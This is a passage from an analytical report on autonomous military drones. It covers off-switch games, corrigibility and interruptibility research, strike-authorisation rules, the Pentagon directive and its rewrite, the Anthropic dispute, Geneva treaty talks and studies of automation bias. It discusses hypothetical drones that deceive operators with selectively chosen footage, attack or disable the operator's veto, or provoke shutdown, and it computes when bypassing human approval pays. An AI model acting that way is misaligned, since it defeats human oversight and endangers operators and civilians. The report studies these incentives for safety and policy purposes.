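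A drone that chooses which pictures to send can still recover some of the missing 60 points by sending pictures that win the operator's approval. It might film a truck from the side that has no red cross on it. It might send the one frame that the recogniser classified with high confidence and leave out nine that it did not. Nobody has to program this deception, because training reinforces whatever behaviour tends to precede approval. If selective pictures cut the veto rate from 30% to 10%, the drone's score rises from 140 to 180, and the records show that a person approved every strike.

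This worry has some theoretical support. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) cites work by Lang and colleagues on how AI systems that learn from the judgements of people who see only part of what the system does can learn to present work that looks good but has hidden flaws. It also cites Emmons and colleagues, who found that a machine trying to help a person can sometimes do better by tampering with what the person observes. The second result comes from an idealised model, so it shows that the incentive can exist, but not how often a real system would act on it.

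### Could a current drone do this?

For Hamilton's story to happen, several things would have to be true:

- The drone's software learned from reward, and a refused strike cost it points.
- The training simulation included the operator or the radio link as something the drone could damage, and damaging it stopped the vetoes.
- During training, the agent either stumbled on this trick often enough to learn from it, or could plan well enough to work it out.
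- The drone could fire without receiving a "yes".

Learning by chance to attack the operator is less likely than it may sound. An agent that starts out acting almost at random would have to hit the operator by accident and then destroy enough extra targets for the training procedure to connect the two events. Meanwhile, any shaping terms in the reward would draw it towards the missile sites. An agent that can plan needs only a model of its situation that includes the tower through which orders arrive to work this out. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that general-purpose AI agents have sometimes worked around restrictions in tests and internal use, with minimal effect on the real world.

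No drone in the public record meets all four conditions. Most drones with learned targeting in Ukraine appear to have learned from labelled images, so training did not reward them for completing a strike or penalise them when someone called it off. Scaleout's software ranks targets by a score, but people wrote the formula, and it ranks only the vehicles that the recogniser finds, not people such as the operator.

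Air-combat agents learn from reward over enormous numbers of practice fights, but none of the published reward formulas for air combat discussed earlier includes an operator who can refuse a shot. The people who could overrule the software on the X-62A were sitting in the aircraft, so an agent could hardly have gained by attacking them. A secret programme might meet all the conditions, but there is no evidence of one.

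If a system did behave this way, testers might well find it first. Wood (2023), in *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?*, argues that weapons testing exists to find such behaviour, and that a drone that fired on its operator would fail the Pentagon's review. He also worries that public outrage over failed tests would encourage developers to hide them. Both points seem right, but one of his own examples shows the limits of testing. In 2007, six F-22 fighters already in service lost navigation and some communications when their computers crashed at the international date line. Apparently no test had simulated a flight across it.

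A similar gap in a simulator could hide a drone's incentive to remove its operator. If the simulator doesn't include an operator, the agent can't learn to attack one there, and a test in the same simulator can't show whether the agent would attack one if it could.

### The off-switch game

For the drone in the story, a veto means only lost points. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) considers a machine that instead treats the veto as information. In the paper's model, a robot tries to maximise what a human values but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the human can let it go ahead or switch it off.

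Suppose a strike has a 90% chance of hitting a valid target, which is worth +10, and a 10% chance of hitting something the commander would never have attacked, which is worth −40. If the drone strikes at once, the expected value is

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5

If the drone asks an operator who never makes mistakes, the operator approves all the good strikes and refuses all the bad ones, so the expected value is 0.9 × 10 = 9. Asking is worth 4 points more than striking without asking, which equals the expected harm it prevents.

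Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this holds generally. If the human always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action would be good or bad. The robot has no reason to disable the switch, because the human will use it only when the action would do harm. A robot that is certain of the action's value gains nothing by waiting.

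### Operators who make mistakes

Real operators sometimes refuse good strikes and approve bad ones. If the operator errs at the same rate e in both directions, the good strikes contribute 9 × (1 − e) and the bad ones −4 × e, so asking is worth

9 − 13e

This is more than 5 only if e is below 4/13, or about 0.31. If the operator is wrong more often than that, a drone that maximises expected value does better by striking without asking.

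Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allow the human to have different error rates for good and bad actions. This makes a big difference here:

| What the drone does | Good strikes approved | Bad strikes approved | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks a perfect operator | 100% | 0% | 9 |
| Asks an operator who is wrong 10% of the time | 90% | 10% | 7.7 |
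| Strikes without asking | – | – | 5 |
| Asks an operator who approves everything | 100% | 100% | 5 |
| Asks an operator who refuses every bad strike and half the good ones | 50% | 0% | 4.5 |
| Goes home | – | – | 0 |

An operator who approves every strike doesn't change the result, and so protects nobody. The drone loses nothing by asking, so in the model it has no incentive to bypass this operator. The cautious operator in the table blocks every bad strike, but refuses so many good ones that the drone does better by bypassing the operator. The break-even point is a refusal rate of about 44% for good strikes, above which bypassing gives the drone a better result.

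The values assigned to the outcomes matter at least as much as the operator's skill. If a wrongful strike is 20 times as bad as a good strike is good, it counts as −200 instead of −40. Striking without asking is then worth −11, so the drone should never do it. With an operator error rate of e, asking is worth 9 − 29e, which is better than going home while e is below about 0.31. That limit is almost the same as before, but above it the drone now goes home instead of attacking without asking.

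Overconfidence has the opposite effect. Suppose the recogniser's scores are too high, so that the drone estimates a 99% chance of a valid target when the real chance is 90%. With the original values, it calculates that striking at once is worth 9.5 and asking is worth 9.9 − 10.3e, where e is the operator's error rate, so it asks only if e is below about 4%. It won't ask an operator who is wrong 10% of the time, even though doing so would raise the real expected value from 5 to 7.7. Poor calibration can therefore undermine the human check as well as the decision threshold.

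Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't recommend making machines as uncertain as possible. A machine that is less certain than the evidence justifies asks for human approval too often and gets less done, and the loss grows when it has more actions to choose from. They also don't think every human should have an off switch. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not give the child one.

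### Where the model fits a drone badly

The original game has a single decision and no penalty for asking. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends it to a series of decisions in which the machine either acts or asks, and learns from reward when to ask. For a drone, the penalty for asking may be the bigger problem. If 44% of valid targets escape while the drone waits, even a perfect operator adds nothing to the expected value. A jammed link could easily cause a delay that long.

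Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also assume that the machine can learn about the objective only from the human's decision. They acknowledge that a machine with other sources of information might disable its off switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide whether to act.

The model has only one human, whose wishes define what counts as good. In a war, the operator's wishes may differ from the commander's or from what the law allows. For example, a machine that always deferred to the battalion commander in the Mekong Delta would have shelled the village.

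The operator and the drone also see different things. Garber and colleagues illustrate the problem with a computer assistant that helps someone delete files. The person knows which version of the operating system is running, while the assistant knows which version the deletion code was written for. These are the payoffs if the code runs:

| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
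| Computer runs the old version | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs the new version | −1 | +5 |

All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. If the assistant always asks, the person does best by saying yes only on the new version, which is worth an average of 1. The assistant can raise the average to 1.75 by asking only about new code and running old code without asking, because old code does little harm on the wrong system. So even a machine that shares the person's goals and works with someone who reasons perfectly may do best by sometimes acting without permission.

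Garber and colleagues prove that a machine with all of the human's information has no need to defer. An operator who only watches the drone's own video may therefore add little if the software interprets the video as well as a person would. The operator adds more by having information the drone lacks, for example that a column of refugees left the next village an hour ago. But in some of the paper's examples, giving the human more information makes the machine defer less often.

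All these results assume the machine's objective is to maximise what people value. None of the combat reward functions described earlier sets that objective, so the off-switch game shows what a better objective could achieve but doesn't predict how a drone trained on kills would behave.

### Interruptions that don't affect training

Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, keep the reward function and change how the agent learns from interruptions. They illustrate the problem with a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for fetching boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and a person then shuts the robot down and carries it in. These interruptions reduce the average reward for going outside to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay inside, although its owner wanted it to fetch boxes.

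"Safely Interruptible Agents" (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) proposes treating an interruption as a temporary override of the agent's behaviour, not as part of the task. The agent should learn as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. Q-learning, a standard training method, already does this under the right conditions. It estimates the value of an action by assuming that the best available action will come next, even if an interruption forces a different one. A related method, Sarsa, uses the action that actually came next, so interruptions distort its estimates, but a simple change to the method corrects this.

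This would remove the incentive for Hamilton's drone to attack the operator. The drone would estimate the mission's value at 200 points with or without the vetoes, so stopping them would not raise the estimate.

The proofs depend on demanding conditions. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the reward function is already correct. The agent must also try every action in every situation infinitely often, so the guarantee holds only in the limit of infinite training. Early in training, the stop button has to fail some of the time, because an agent that always stops at the same point might never learn what lies beyond it. A stop button that sometimes fails is acceptable in a simulator but not on a live weapon.

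An agent that learns as if interruptions never happened learns nothing from them about its objective, which is a bigger problem for drones than for warehouse robots. If the operator stops a drone from attacking an ambulance, it will propose the same attack again. In the off-switch game, the agent would treat the operator's refusal as evidence that its objective was wrong.

### Corrigibility

Soares and colleagues call a system corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it or shut it down. It should not deceive or manipulate them. It should repair a broken safety mechanism or at least report it, and any systems it creates should be correctable too.

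Soares and colleagues studied a simplified version of the problem, in which an agent has one goal for normal operation and another for when someone presses a shutdown button. It is hard to decide how much shutting down should be worth. In the drone example, suppose a completed strike earns 10 points and a vetoed strike earns c points. The drone can gain by preventing vetoes if c is below 10, and by provoking them if c is above 10, perhaps by aiming at something the operator is certain to refuse. Soares and colleagues prove that both kinds of incentive appear in their model, and warn that an agent might deliberately do harm to get someone to press the button.

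Setting c to exactly 10 makes a veto worth as much as a successful strike, but only until something else in the reward changes. If firing a missile subtracts a point, a successful strike is worth 9, and a veto worth 10 scores higher. Even with the two rewards equal, the drone would have no reason to prefer a missile site to a target its operator was going to refuse. It would also have no reason to keep the veto working, which is one requirement of corrigibility. None of the proposals that Soares and colleagues examined met all their requirements.

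In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) suggest building systems whose only final goal is to be shut down. They argue that this would avoid some dangerous incentives, and that designers could stop such a system from manipulating people into shutting it down. The proposal would be hard to accept in a weapon, because the system's quickest way to get shut down might be to aim at friendly troops.

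Soares and colleagues were mainly concerned with future systems at least as intelligent as people. They say a simple agent can easily be made to stop at the press of a button, but that this becomes difficult once an agent can consider disabling the button or manipulating the person who presses it. On the public evidence, the drones flying in late 2026 are simple agents in this sense, so an ordinary stop command should work on them whatever objective they learned, as long as someone sends it in time and the signal gets through.

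## Who must authorise a strike, and under which rules

An operator who can stop a drone is usually the last of several people with a say in the strike. Most Western armed forces divide the decision into steps, though the order and job titles vary. A headquarters may spend days on these steps when planning an attack on a bunker, while a drone crew at the front may complete them in under a minute, with one officer handling most of them.

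### From identification to abort

Suppose a drone has flagged an army truck parked in a village, and its operator has a working video link.

The first step is positive identification, which American forces use to mean reasonable certainty that an object is a legitimate military target. An analyst compares the video with other available evidence, such as radio intercepts or footage from an earlier flight. This could catch a misidentification, such as a tractor that the model classified as a rocket launcher, but it is less likely to catch a misspecified objective. An analyst who checks only whether the object is an army truck would let an army ambulance through, because it is also an army truck.

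Someone then checks the position against the no-strike list, a register of places that forces may not attack, such as hospitals, schools and embassies. The list can make up for a class missing from the training labels, since it covers a clinic even if the recogniser has only learned the label "building". It doesn't protect a moving ambulance, and it works only if the crew has it. In 2015 an American gunship destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, that was on the no-strike list. The gunship's crew had taken off in a hurry without loading the list.

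A collateral damage estimate forecasts how many civilians a particular weapon would harm at a particular place and time. Analysts combine the size of the blast with the type of building and the number of people likely to be nearby. The published combat rewards leave out this estimate, as did the drone's score in the convoy example. If the estimate counts only the people the drone has detected, it misses anyone the drone missed. The American method also does not account for unknown passers-by.

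A legal adviser then considers whether the target is lawful, whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and whether a different weapon or time would do less harm. Article 82 of Additional Protocol I requires states to make such advisers available to commanders. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its forces use legal advisers too. The lawyer is probably best placed to notice that a category is wrong, for instance that the software's "soldier" category includes men who have surrendered. But the lawyer would need to know how the annotators labelled their images to notice this from the file, which may hold only a picture and a score.

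A commander of the required rank decides whether to strike. Armies usually reserve strikes with more expected civilian harm for more senior officers. If the limits are strict enough, this step could catch a bad decision threshold, such as one that treats a wrongful killing as no worse than a missed truck. The order that reportedly let mid-ranking Israeli officers risk up to 20 civilian deaths in a strike loosened these limits.

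At release, the person who fires confirms that the drone is still tracking the approved truck and that the surroundings have not changed. This check should reveal whether the track has jumped from the truck to a bus. After release, the crew can still abort if they have a working link, a few seconds, and somewhere harmless to steer the drone. Article 57 of the protocol requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one, or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

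Each person in the authorisation chain looks at one target at a time. Across a hundred proposed strikes, they might refuse three on ambulances and never learn that the training labels class ambulances as trucks. Someone would have to collect the refusals and send them to the engineers, and the chain does not include that step.

### Approving an area instead of a target

If jamming cuts the link, nobody can look at the target before the attack, so every approval has to come before launch. The commander then approves an area, a period and a class of target, for example, army trucks on a certain stretch of road between 2 and 3 p.m.

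The same steps still exist, but the people carrying them out have much less information. For positive identification, they must judge how reliable the recogniser is on that road. The no-strike list becomes a set of boundaries on the drone's map. The damage estimate has to cover everyone who might come along during the hour, and the lawyer is in effect reviewing a rule rather than a strike. The release step happens at launch. Instead of an abort option, the drone may have a timer that makes it return or destroy itself.

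The chance of a wrongful flag depends heavily on the length of the period. As an invented example, suppose civilian vehicles enter the area at random, averaging three an hour, and the recogniser wrongly flags 5% of them. Army ambulances also pass at random, averaging one an hour, and the recogniser flags 95% of them because its labels class them as trucks. If n is the average number of wrongful flags in the period, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−n). For civilian vehicles over one hour, n is 3 × 0.05 = 0.15, so the chance is 14%.

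| Approved period | Chance of flagging a civilian vehicle by mistake | Chance of flagging an army ambulance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 2% | 15% |
| 1 hour | 14% | 61% |
| 3 hours | 36% | 94% |

Shortening the period reduces both risks, whereas a better camera would lower only the figures in the middle column. A commander who checked the road just before launch and correctly saw no ambulance would still have approved a mission with a 61% chance of flagging one. Limiting the number of attacks also helps, because it caps the damage from a mistake in the class.

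The choice of target class also affects how quickly an approval goes out of date. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops temporarily but is carrying passengers again before the strike. A tank or a military radar is a military objective by nature and doesn't change back. The ICRC therefore wants states to restrict autonomous weapons to objectives that are military by nature. This restriction would protect the bus, but not an ambulance that the software classifies as a "military truck" because its labels are wrong.

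An artillery shell lands within a minute or two at a place somebody chose, whereas a drone may search for an hour and choose its own target. This difference weakens one defence of approval before launch, which is that armies have always used weapons they can't recall. The duty to cancel an attack applies when a problem becomes apparent, and if the link to the drone is down, the problem may not become apparent to anyone.

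### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The main American rule is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It mainly requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators "to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". The US government explained in 2018 that people can exercise this judgement without manually controlling the weapon, by deciding how, when, where and why to use it. Approval before launch can therefore satisfy the directive, which has no general requirement for a human in the loop.

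On such a mission, the directive requires the weapon to complete its attacks within the period and area that the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further input. Developers must also reduce the likelihood and consequences of failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", the department's term for force that harms people or objects the operators did not mean to target. If a drone sent to attack trucks hit an ambulance instead, that would count. If a commander knowingly accepted ambulances as targets, the engagement would be intended, and only the law of war would prohibit it.

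Senior officials must also review most autonomous weapons twice, once before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, along with the official in charge of research for the first and the official in charge of acquisition for the second.

Several kinds of weapon are exempt:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, provided they have no autonomous mode
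- supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or overwhelming attacks by striking objects such as missiles
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels in the same way
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need, but the law of war still applies.

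Under these definitions, a guidance kit that follows a target chosen by its operator needs no senior review. Most drones with learned targeting in Ukraine work this way. A drone that can also pick a target from a stored set of types needs senior review, even if its users never switch that mode on. The difference between the two may be a software update. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that the definitions need an update rather than an overhaul, while people disagree about what an autonomous weapon is.

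Outsiders cannot easily tell how strictly the department applies the reviews. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* says the department has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through them.

### The order to rewrite it

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which directs the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required yearly reviews after that to keep up with AI's changing capabilities.

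Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator and former Marine, objected a week later in a letter to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth. According to DefenseScoop, he warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that countries hosting American bases might then restrict access to them. An enemy would therefore have a reason to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident. This last argument deserves more attention than it usually gets, because it gives military planners a selfish reason to care about misspecification. If a weapon reliably attacks anything with a certain shape, an opponent who works out the shape can choose what it attacks.

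There is a reasonable case for revising the directive, since the 2023 text predates most of the drones described in this report and annual reviews could tighten the rules as easily as loosen them. The deadline passed on 3 September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text presumably remains in force. The defence act for fiscal 2024 requires the department to tell the defence committees in Congress within 30 days of changing the directive, so legislators may learn of a revision before the public does. The act for fiscal 2025 added an annual report, until 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

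The department is also reorganising the units that would use these weapons. On 30 September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which is meant to bring the services' scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that calls for the command to begin operating on 1 October 2027. The Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January.

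A new command of this type needs legislation. If Congress does not pass any, the memo allows Hegseth to delegate powers he already has. The milestones Vincent lists cover the commander, career paths in robotics and powers to buy equipment, but not weapons reviews or civilian harm. Gallego had asked in June whether the Pentagon's existing autonomous warfare group had any staff assigned to civilian harm.

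### Anthropic's refusal

A company that sells AI to an army can ask for stricter limits than the government's own. Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. In January 2026 the Pentagon decided that its AI contracts should permit "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons.

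Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in February that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that current AI models were not reliable enough to power them. He added that the company had offered to help with research to improve their reliability. The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in weapons that operate without human involvement. It objected to a private supplier deciding how the armed forces may use something they have bought, arguing that the law already sets the limits.

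The Pentagon's objection has some merit. A supplier is outside the chain of command, is not accountable to voters, and might withdraw a product in the middle of a war. But "lawful" is a weak limit on autonomous weapons in particular, because no American statute bans them and the directive permits those that pass review or get a waiver. The department also controls the directive, and the president ordered it rewritten about three months after the argument peaked.

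OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon at the end of February. The terms it published bar its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Since the directive has no general requirement for human control, this clause restricts less than it first appears to.

On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued in March. On 26 March a federal judge in California blocked the president's order and one form of the designation, finding that the government had probably punished the company for its speech. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second designation, made under a different law. Together, the rulings kept Anthropic out of Pentagon contracts but let other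 agencies use its models while the litigation continued. Neither case depends on whether fully autonomous weapons are lawful.

### Britain and NATO

British Ministry of Defence policy from 2022 requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. It does not specify whether that involvement must come before launch or during the attack. NATO's 2021 AI strategy covers all military AI and calls for "appropriate levels of judgment and care". It also requires that people be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways, which is more relevant to misspecified objectives. The British and American standards both depend on the word "appropriate", and an officer could read either as permitting the mission on the road.

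### The treaty talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols for particular weapons. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any of them can block a decision. On 4 September 2026, a group of government experts agreed on elements that a future instrument could contain.

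Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports that on 29 October a committee of the UN General Assembly voted by 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, for a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against. But an instrument need not be binding, and Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counts far fewer states in favour of a binding one. Jurist notes that even those 98 include states that are only open to negotiating it.

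The treaty's Seventh Review Conference, which ended on 21 November, gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to elaborate an instrument. Jurist reports that states will decide only after the drafting whether the result will be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a significant step forward. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. The group now has an instrument to draft, whereas before it had only elements to discuss. However, opponents of a treaty gave up very little, because they can block a protocol in 2028 under the same rule.

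Russia gave its reasons at a preparatory meeting in September, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript. Its delegate said that existing law already applies in full and that he saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. He also said that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war, and that each state should decide how to control them. The American delegate wanted more time to work out how existing rules apply, with states voluntarily sharing accounts of their practice. India warned against stigmatising new technology and pointed out that states face different threats. In a statement to the expert group, Turkey opposed any step towards a binding instrument.

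The states on the other side, led by Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, argue that the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions. Austria told the September meeting that without common rules, states would interpret the law in many different ways, which could undermine it. South Africa and Switzerland also wanted negotiations, though Switzerland was open to combining binding rules with political commitments.

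Russia is right that existing law already prohibits indiscriminate attacks, whatever the technology, so a treaty that merely repeated this would add little. Existing law doesn't specify who has to check a machine's objective, at what stage, or against what evidence. Two armies could accept the prohibition in good faith, and only one of them might think to test its recogniser on ambulances. A treaty could help if it specified these checks and states with advanced drones signed it.

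### What the text requires of people

Campaigners and the ICRC often describe their aim as "meaningful human control". The British organisation Article 36 popularised the phrase in 2013, and it has never had an agreed definition.

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control in 2018. The system's behaviour must respond to the relevant reasons of the people in charge, including moral reasons, and the outcome must be traceable to at least one person who understood the system and their own responsibility for it. The first condition comes close to requiring a correct specification. A drone that can't distinguish ambulances from trucks fails it however many people approve the launch, because the presence of wounded people doesn't change what the drone does.

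The Geneva drafts use a less demanding phrase but give more detail about what it involves. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's draft of last December, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It listed measures that closely match approval before launch. States should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks a weapon can carry out autonomously. The weapon should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without a person, including through machine learning during the mission. It should be possible to deactivate the weapon in time, or the weapon should be able to destroy or neutralise itself. The draft also recommended realistic testing and measures against bias in training data, but said only that states "should" do these things.

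By September, several provisions had been removed or weakened. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records that the chair removed a paragraph against manufacturing or transferring weapons that nobody could use lawfully. He explained that some delegations would not accept "shall" and that "should" risked watering down existing obligations. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on further changes, and that the final version no longer refers to design and development or to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. France said that limits on a system changing its own mission parameters were also missing.

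These cuts affect specification errors more than most other risks, because people set much of a drone's kill objective during development, and requirements for predictability and traceability would have given outsiders some reason to ask about their choices. The chair told the September meeting that the text keeps measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life, so it still covers those choices to some extent.

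The final text also moved "human" after "control", so that it reads "control and human judgment". According to a United Nations transcript, Greece told the group that it preferred the earlier wording but could accept the new one because the text makes clear that people exercise the control. Italy described the control as direct or indirect.

Most of the difficulty with a jammed drone depends on what a person has selected. Another United Nations transcript records the chair's understanding of this point on the last day. He distinguished between planners picking out a specific group of targets themselves, such as a particular enemy formation, and planners giving the weapon a class of target and letting it determine which objects to attack. A weapon that can make that determination falls within the group's description of a lethal autonomous weapon, whatever its designers built it for. A drone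 sent to find army trucks on a road would therefore be covered, even if a commander had approved the road, the hour and the class of target.

The requirements for control and human judgement apply to a covered drone, but being covered does not make it unlawful. States already disagree about what those requirements demand. Turkey stated for the record that they do not demand constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use, and that a weapon may act autonomously within parameters a person has authorised beforehand. On that reading, the commander exercised the necessary control at launch. The ICRC would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, which would rule out a "soldier" class, but its proposed text would still allow a drone to hunt for military trucks without a link.

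## How well human reviewers catch wrong targets

The rules for authorising a strike mostly assume that a human reviewer will notice when a target is wrong. In the earlier false-alarm example, a recogniser flagged 590 people in an invented town, of whom 95 were fighters and 495 were not. Suppose a reviewer checks every flag, approves 95% of the fighters and stops 60% of the others. The reviewer approves about 90 strikes on fighters and 198 on other people, so 69% of the 288 approved strikes are wrong.

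This reviewer has still prevented 297 wrongful strikes. The table shows how much better the reviewer would have to be.

| False flags stopped | Fighters approved | Others approved | Approved strikes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90 | 495 | 85% |
| 60% | 90 | 198 | 69% |
| 80% | 90 | 99 | 52% |
| 90% | 90 | 50 | 35% |
| 98% | 90 | 10 | 10% |

If a wrongful strike is 20 times as bad as a miss, even 10% is too many, and the reviewer has to stop about 99% of the false flags.

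At five minutes per flag, the review takes 49 hours. At 20 seconds, the time one Israeli officer gave for Lavender's targets, it takes a little over three. (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, think that early reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong.)

On the empty front line in the same set of examples, the recogniser flagged 171 tanks and one other object. The same reviewer would wrongly reject about nine of those tanks and have a 60% chance of catching the one mistake. A commander could reasonably decide that review isn't worth the delay there, but it matters most in the town, where it is also hardest to do.

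### Mistakes that the reviewer and the machine share

A reviewer who stops only 60% of false flags could still score well on an ordinary test. An army might show its reviewers random pictures of people in the town and find that they correctly recognise 95% of the civilians. If their errors were unrelated to the machine's, they would wrongly approve only about 25 of the 495 false flags.

But the recogniser selected those 495 people because they looked like fighters in the image, so they are not a random sample. Some may have been carrying a long pipe or wearing a dark jacket with bulging pockets. A reviewer looking at the same blurred frame sees the same pipe or jacket, and so is more likely to be wrong where the machine is wrong.

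Adding reviewers helps much less when their errors are correlated. If each new reviewer made independent mistakes at the original rates, a second reviewer would cut the share of wrong strikes from 69% to 48%, and a total of five would cut it to about 6%. But if the 198 people the first reviewer approved look like fighters to anyone who sees the same frame, later reviewers will approve them too.

Different evidence helps more than extra reviewers. Suppose the army also has phone intercepts that support 80% of the fighters and wrongly support 5% of the others, independently of how anyone looks. Requiring that support leaves 72 strikes on fighters and 10 on other people, so about 12% are wrong. The price is 18 fighters who get away. (These rates are invented too.)

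Working with a machine can also affect how a person classifies images later. In the three experiments in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), people classified ambiguous images with help from an AI that made systematic errors. In the third experiment, they kept making the same errors after the AI was gone and did not improve over successive trials. They also showed the same bias on images that were evenly balanced between the two classes. An army that trains new analysts alongside its recogniser might therefore end up with analysts who make the recogniser's errors even when working without it.

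### Random advice about whom to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested how readily people would abandon a correct judgement when a machine disagreed. The researchers first reminded participants that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight grey images, each marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilians and shown for 0.65 seconds. One image then came back without its symbol, and they had to say which it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

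The first experiment had 135 participants from a university and the second had 423 online. Although the robot had told them it could be wrong, people reversed their identification in 58.3% of the cases where it disagreed in the first experiment and 67.3% in the second. Their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8% in the first and from 65.0% to 41.3% in the second. Making the robot physically present had no effect, and making it more humanlike had only a small effect.

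Participants who believed the robot was more accurate than they were had reason to change their minds. A person who is right 72% of the time and believes the robot is right 80% of the time should give way when they disagree, because the robot would then be right in about 61% of their disagreements. The mistake was the belief itself, since participants in the second experiment rated the robot's ability at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9 with no evidence that it was any good. *People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence* reports a similar result from a task in which lay participants had to pick the terrorist from a set of people. None of those who chose unaided picked person C, but 35% did so after hearing that an AI had.

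Holbrook and colleagues say that their task does not resemble real military procedures. It tested memory, and the symbol had disappeared by the time the robot spoke, so participants could not check it. A drone operator can usually look at the video again. The participants were also not soldiers, and they never learned whether their answers were right. Real operators also lack that feedback when nobody assesses what a drone has hit.

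More encouragingly, people who had first identified civilians were less likely to change their minds than people who had first identified enemies, which suggests some reluctance to kill even in a game.

### Aircraft identification in nine countries and at West Point

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a larger experiment in which participants could check the advice against the picture. It surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each person had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then got advice from an AI or a human analyst, described as either well tested or still in testing, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was correct.

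People switched in 23% of the rounds with advice. They switched about 3 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds both gave them less time and hid more of the aircraft, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from time pressure. People with a middling knowledge of AI relied on the AI most, more than those with the least knowledge. A short briefing on AI could therefore make a novice's automation bias worse.

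Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025 and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, a careful look was enough to get the right answer. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all these rounds, including those where the advice was right, and the public did so in 9.0%. When the AI was wrong, cadets had an estimated 8.3% chance of following it and the public 18.2%, after adjusting for practice scores and other differences.

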